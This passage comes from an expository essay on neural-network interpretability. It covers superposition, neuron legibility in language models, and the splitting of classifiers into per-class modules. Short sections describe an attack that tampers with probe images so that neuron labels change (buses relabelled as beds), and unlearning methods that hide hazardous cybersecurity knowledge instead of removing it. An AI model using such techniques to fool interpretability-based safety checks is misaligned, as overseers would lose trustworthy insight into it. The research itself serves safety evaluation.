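|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the prediction | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |

The prediction works best when the layer is narrow, because the scores can then change in only a few ways. If the layer has two numbers, they determine all ten scores, so any successful attack must shift the scores in a pattern close to the predicted one. With one dimension per class, the correlation almost disappears. However, the correlation can also be high without a narrow layer. Strengthening weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

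Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Other explanations may also apply, such as networks relying on patterns that are predictive but easily disturbed. The VGG-19 that Suri and Evans attacked had 512 neurons in its last hidden layer and only ten classes, yet PGD fooled it 99.9% of the time. A lack of room for the class directions can't easily explain that, although superposition in earlier layers might.

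### The case for neurons

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic judged that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because so many neurons are polysemantic. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in the small language model they studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In an OpenAI project he started that year, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary entries seemed easier to understand.

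Arora and colleagues showed that part of this apparent advantage came from comparing the wrong units. Earlier studies had compared autoencoder features with the outputs of the down-projection, not with the hidden units that feed it. They repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences whose next verb must agree with a singular or plural subject. They looked for a circuit, a set of units that is enough to keep the model's preference for the right verb when every other unit is fixed at its average activation. Removing the circuit should also destroy the preference.

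On subject-verb agreement, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of down-projection outputs. With a better method of ranking units, about 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two words as two) were enough for almost all of the task, in a model with about 459,000 neurons. Circuits of autoencoder features were about as small. Neurons also have an advantage in accounting for every effect, because an autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly and the part it misses may matter. Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, but Arora and colleagues also traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Changing the activations of the neurons for an intermediate step changed the answer.

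Cammarata's essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, goes further and disputes the evidence that made superposition popular. One well-known example was a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1, in which a car detector seemed to store its information across unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata helped find that circuit and now says no later neuron retrieves the information.

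Cammarata also retrained the network with newer architectural features. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99% to 100% were. In versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, he found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. If superposition explained polysemantic neurons, each neuron in a smaller network should instead respond to more unrelated things.

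For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Some neurons look polysemantic only because their job has grown. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations.

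Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that seems to have no consistent role if one considers only its inputs. It fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention "John".

However, they also found that each fact is spread across many neurons, so an experimenter usually has to change many of them before the model answers wrongly. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so a person can still understand how the model recalls it. But testing each neuron separately would probably miss the set whose removal makes the model forget the fact.

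### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to 0, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

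inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied on the forum LessWrong with measurements of 23 open models from several families. They took the same 2.9% rise in loss as the limit and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. But the number of neurons needed still rose.

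| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even the smallest share in that family is nearly three times the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept in their experts. Part of the difference arises because the 7.8% excludes their model's shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, though 12% would have been enough if all the neurons had been selected from a single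 pool.

They also question why neurons in experts look so selective. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, has already sorted the tokens, so each neuron sees only a narrow range of them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. They have not checked the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and they note that its router depends less on which token it is sorting.

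Single neurons may still be understandable despite these counts, but understanding each one is far from understanding how they work together. A set of 286,000 neurons contains about 41 billion pairs, and the earlier experiments showed that a model can keep working after losing any two of four critical units, yet its performance collapses when all four are removed.

### Clean neurons and crowded vectors

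The evidence for superposition and the evidence for clean neurons come largely from different parts of a network. The 20 hidden units in Gorton and Lewis's small networks apply no activation function, so they are not neurons in the usual sense. They are closer to a transformer's residual stream, the vector it keeps for each token, which Stevinson and colleagues designed their linear network to imitate.

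Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that well-trained models at or near full capacity probably have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. The residual stream also has much more to compress. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write into a vector of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons per number. Their output directions can't all be at right angles to each other, even if every neuron has a single clear function.

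If this is right, a neuron may be a poor unit for describing how an error spreads, though it may be a good one for describing what a network computes. When a neuron's activation is wrong, the error enters the shared vector along a direction that overlaps with the outputs of many other neurons, and later layers may process it as a small change in all of them. An attacker can aim many such changes at one target, as in the example with 100 features.

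Directions in the residual stream may not be a dependable alternative. The mathematics of superposition usually assumes that a feature is a direction and that the feature's strength is the distance along that direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a vector that made a language model perform four tasks, depending on how strongly he added it to the activations. He also trained two vectors that each made the model perform one task when added alone, but a third, unrelated task when added together. So an analyst who replaced neurons with directions would still have to test the directions in combination.

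### Legible neurons and robust networks

The measurements in favour of neurons concern legibility (whether people can tell what a network's parts do) rather than robustness, and most were made on ordinary text. The 2.9% rise in loss, for example, is an average. If the loss was originally 2 per token, it rose by 0.058. The model could have become slightly less accurate on every token, or it could have become badly wrong on about one token in 170, with the loss on that token rising by 10, and stayed the same on the rest.

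Weak activations that are harmless on average can also be dangerous when their effects add up. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts and removed the other 3,776. If each removed activation shifted some output score by 0.01 in a random direction, the shifts would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.6. If an attacker could make them all point the same way, the total would be about 38. Nothing suggests that an attacker has that much control over a real model, but tests on ordinary text can't show how much control is possible.

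testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related criticism. One purpose of interpretability is to predict harmful behaviour before it occurs, so the choice of texts matters a great deal. The post asks which texts the Goodfire results rest on and proposes tests with jailbreaks, gibberish, and "glitch tokens" that make models behave strangely.

One experiment by Tigges and colleagues goes beyond ordinary text. Given a neuron's description, a model could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the description remained useful for very strong activations. But a safety monitor would need the neuron to stay inactive on every text that doesn't match its description, and the experiment doesn't show that.

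Legible neurons can still help to expose weaknesses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how they hid it. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to do so.

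Descriptions of neurons can also be fragile. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) tested two programs that label the channels of image classifiers. Network Dissection compares where a channel fires most strongly with labelled parts of images. MILAN writes a phrase about the images that activate the channel most. Srivastava and colleagues left the classifier alone and changed only the images that the programs used to study it.

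They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is too little for a person to notice. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained to recognise places, this changed about 6% of Network Dissection's labels and 29% of MILAN's. With a standard deviation of 0.05, these rose to 18% and 42%. Some of MILAN's changes may be trivial, because the researchers judged them with an automatic phrase-similarity score that, in another experiment, counted a change from "plants" to "green grass" as a new description.

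Deliberate changes had a far larger effect. Srivastava and colleagues altered less than 10% of the images, changing each pixel by at most 4/255, and this changed over 95% of the labels that Network Dissection gave in later layers. In some cases they could also choose the new label. Altering 800 of 36,500 images changed MILAN's description of one channel from buses to beds.

The attack changed the channel's label by lowering its activation wherever an image showed a bus and raising it wherever there was a bed. The new label accurately described how the channel behaved on the altered images, where the original description, though true of ordinary images, was false. A safety argument that relies on a channel detecting pedestrians would therefore need evidence that the channel still does so when someone has tampered with the image.

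### Splitting a network into parts

If single neurons are too small a unit, groups of neurons might work better. Engineers check ordinary software one module at a time. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) ask when a classifier can be divided in a similar way. They make one part for each class by copying the network and switching off about half of its neurons or channels. Each part scores its own class, and the combined model chooses the class with the highest score.

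A division has to meet three conditions in their experiments:

- The combined model disagrees with the original on at most 10% of inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change can switch the answer.
- No two parts share more than half of the neurons that either of them uses.
- Each part leaves out at least 30% of the original network.

To find inputs near the boundary, they take the 20% of test inputs with the smallest gap between the original network's two highest scores. This gap is a convenient substitute for distance to the boundary, but a small gap doesn't always mean that the boundary is close.

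Both kinds of condition are necessary. One standard pruning method, which removes individual weights, produced parts that disagreed with the original on only 1% of these inputs, but the parts overlapped by 99%, so the method had in effect made the same network 14 times. Methods that removed whole neurons according to general importance produced parts that disagreed with the original on 35% to 38% of the inputs.

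Lee and colleagues' own method learns which neurons each class needs. It met all the conditions in only one of the four cases they tested.

| Network and task | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Meets all conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 14 types of encyclopedia entry | 5.2% | 36% | Yes |
| BERT, 4 types of news story | 21.3% | 40% | No |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | Above the limit | Within the limit | No |
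| DeiT (a vision transformer), CIFAR-10 | Above the limit | Within the limit | No |

According to the abstract, language transformers largely preserve their behaviour when divided, but the same small BERT model passed on one task and failed on the other. Lee and colleagues suggest that each part's job is harder when there are only four classes, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

Even with the successful division, an engineer can't check one part and trust the result. The part for one of the 14 classes disagreed with the original on 51% of inputs near the boundary. The combined model still did well because the other parts' scores made up for that part's mistakes. The 5.2% is also an average over sampled texts, so it doesn't measure how easily someone could find texts on which the two models disagree.

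In the image classifiers, every setting that made the parts more distinct also made them less faithful to the original. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the networks sharing features across many classes. For example, a channel that detects fur may be easy to describe but still be needed to recognise cats, dogs and deer. An engineer checking how such a network recognises dogs would have to include much of what it uses for the other animals.
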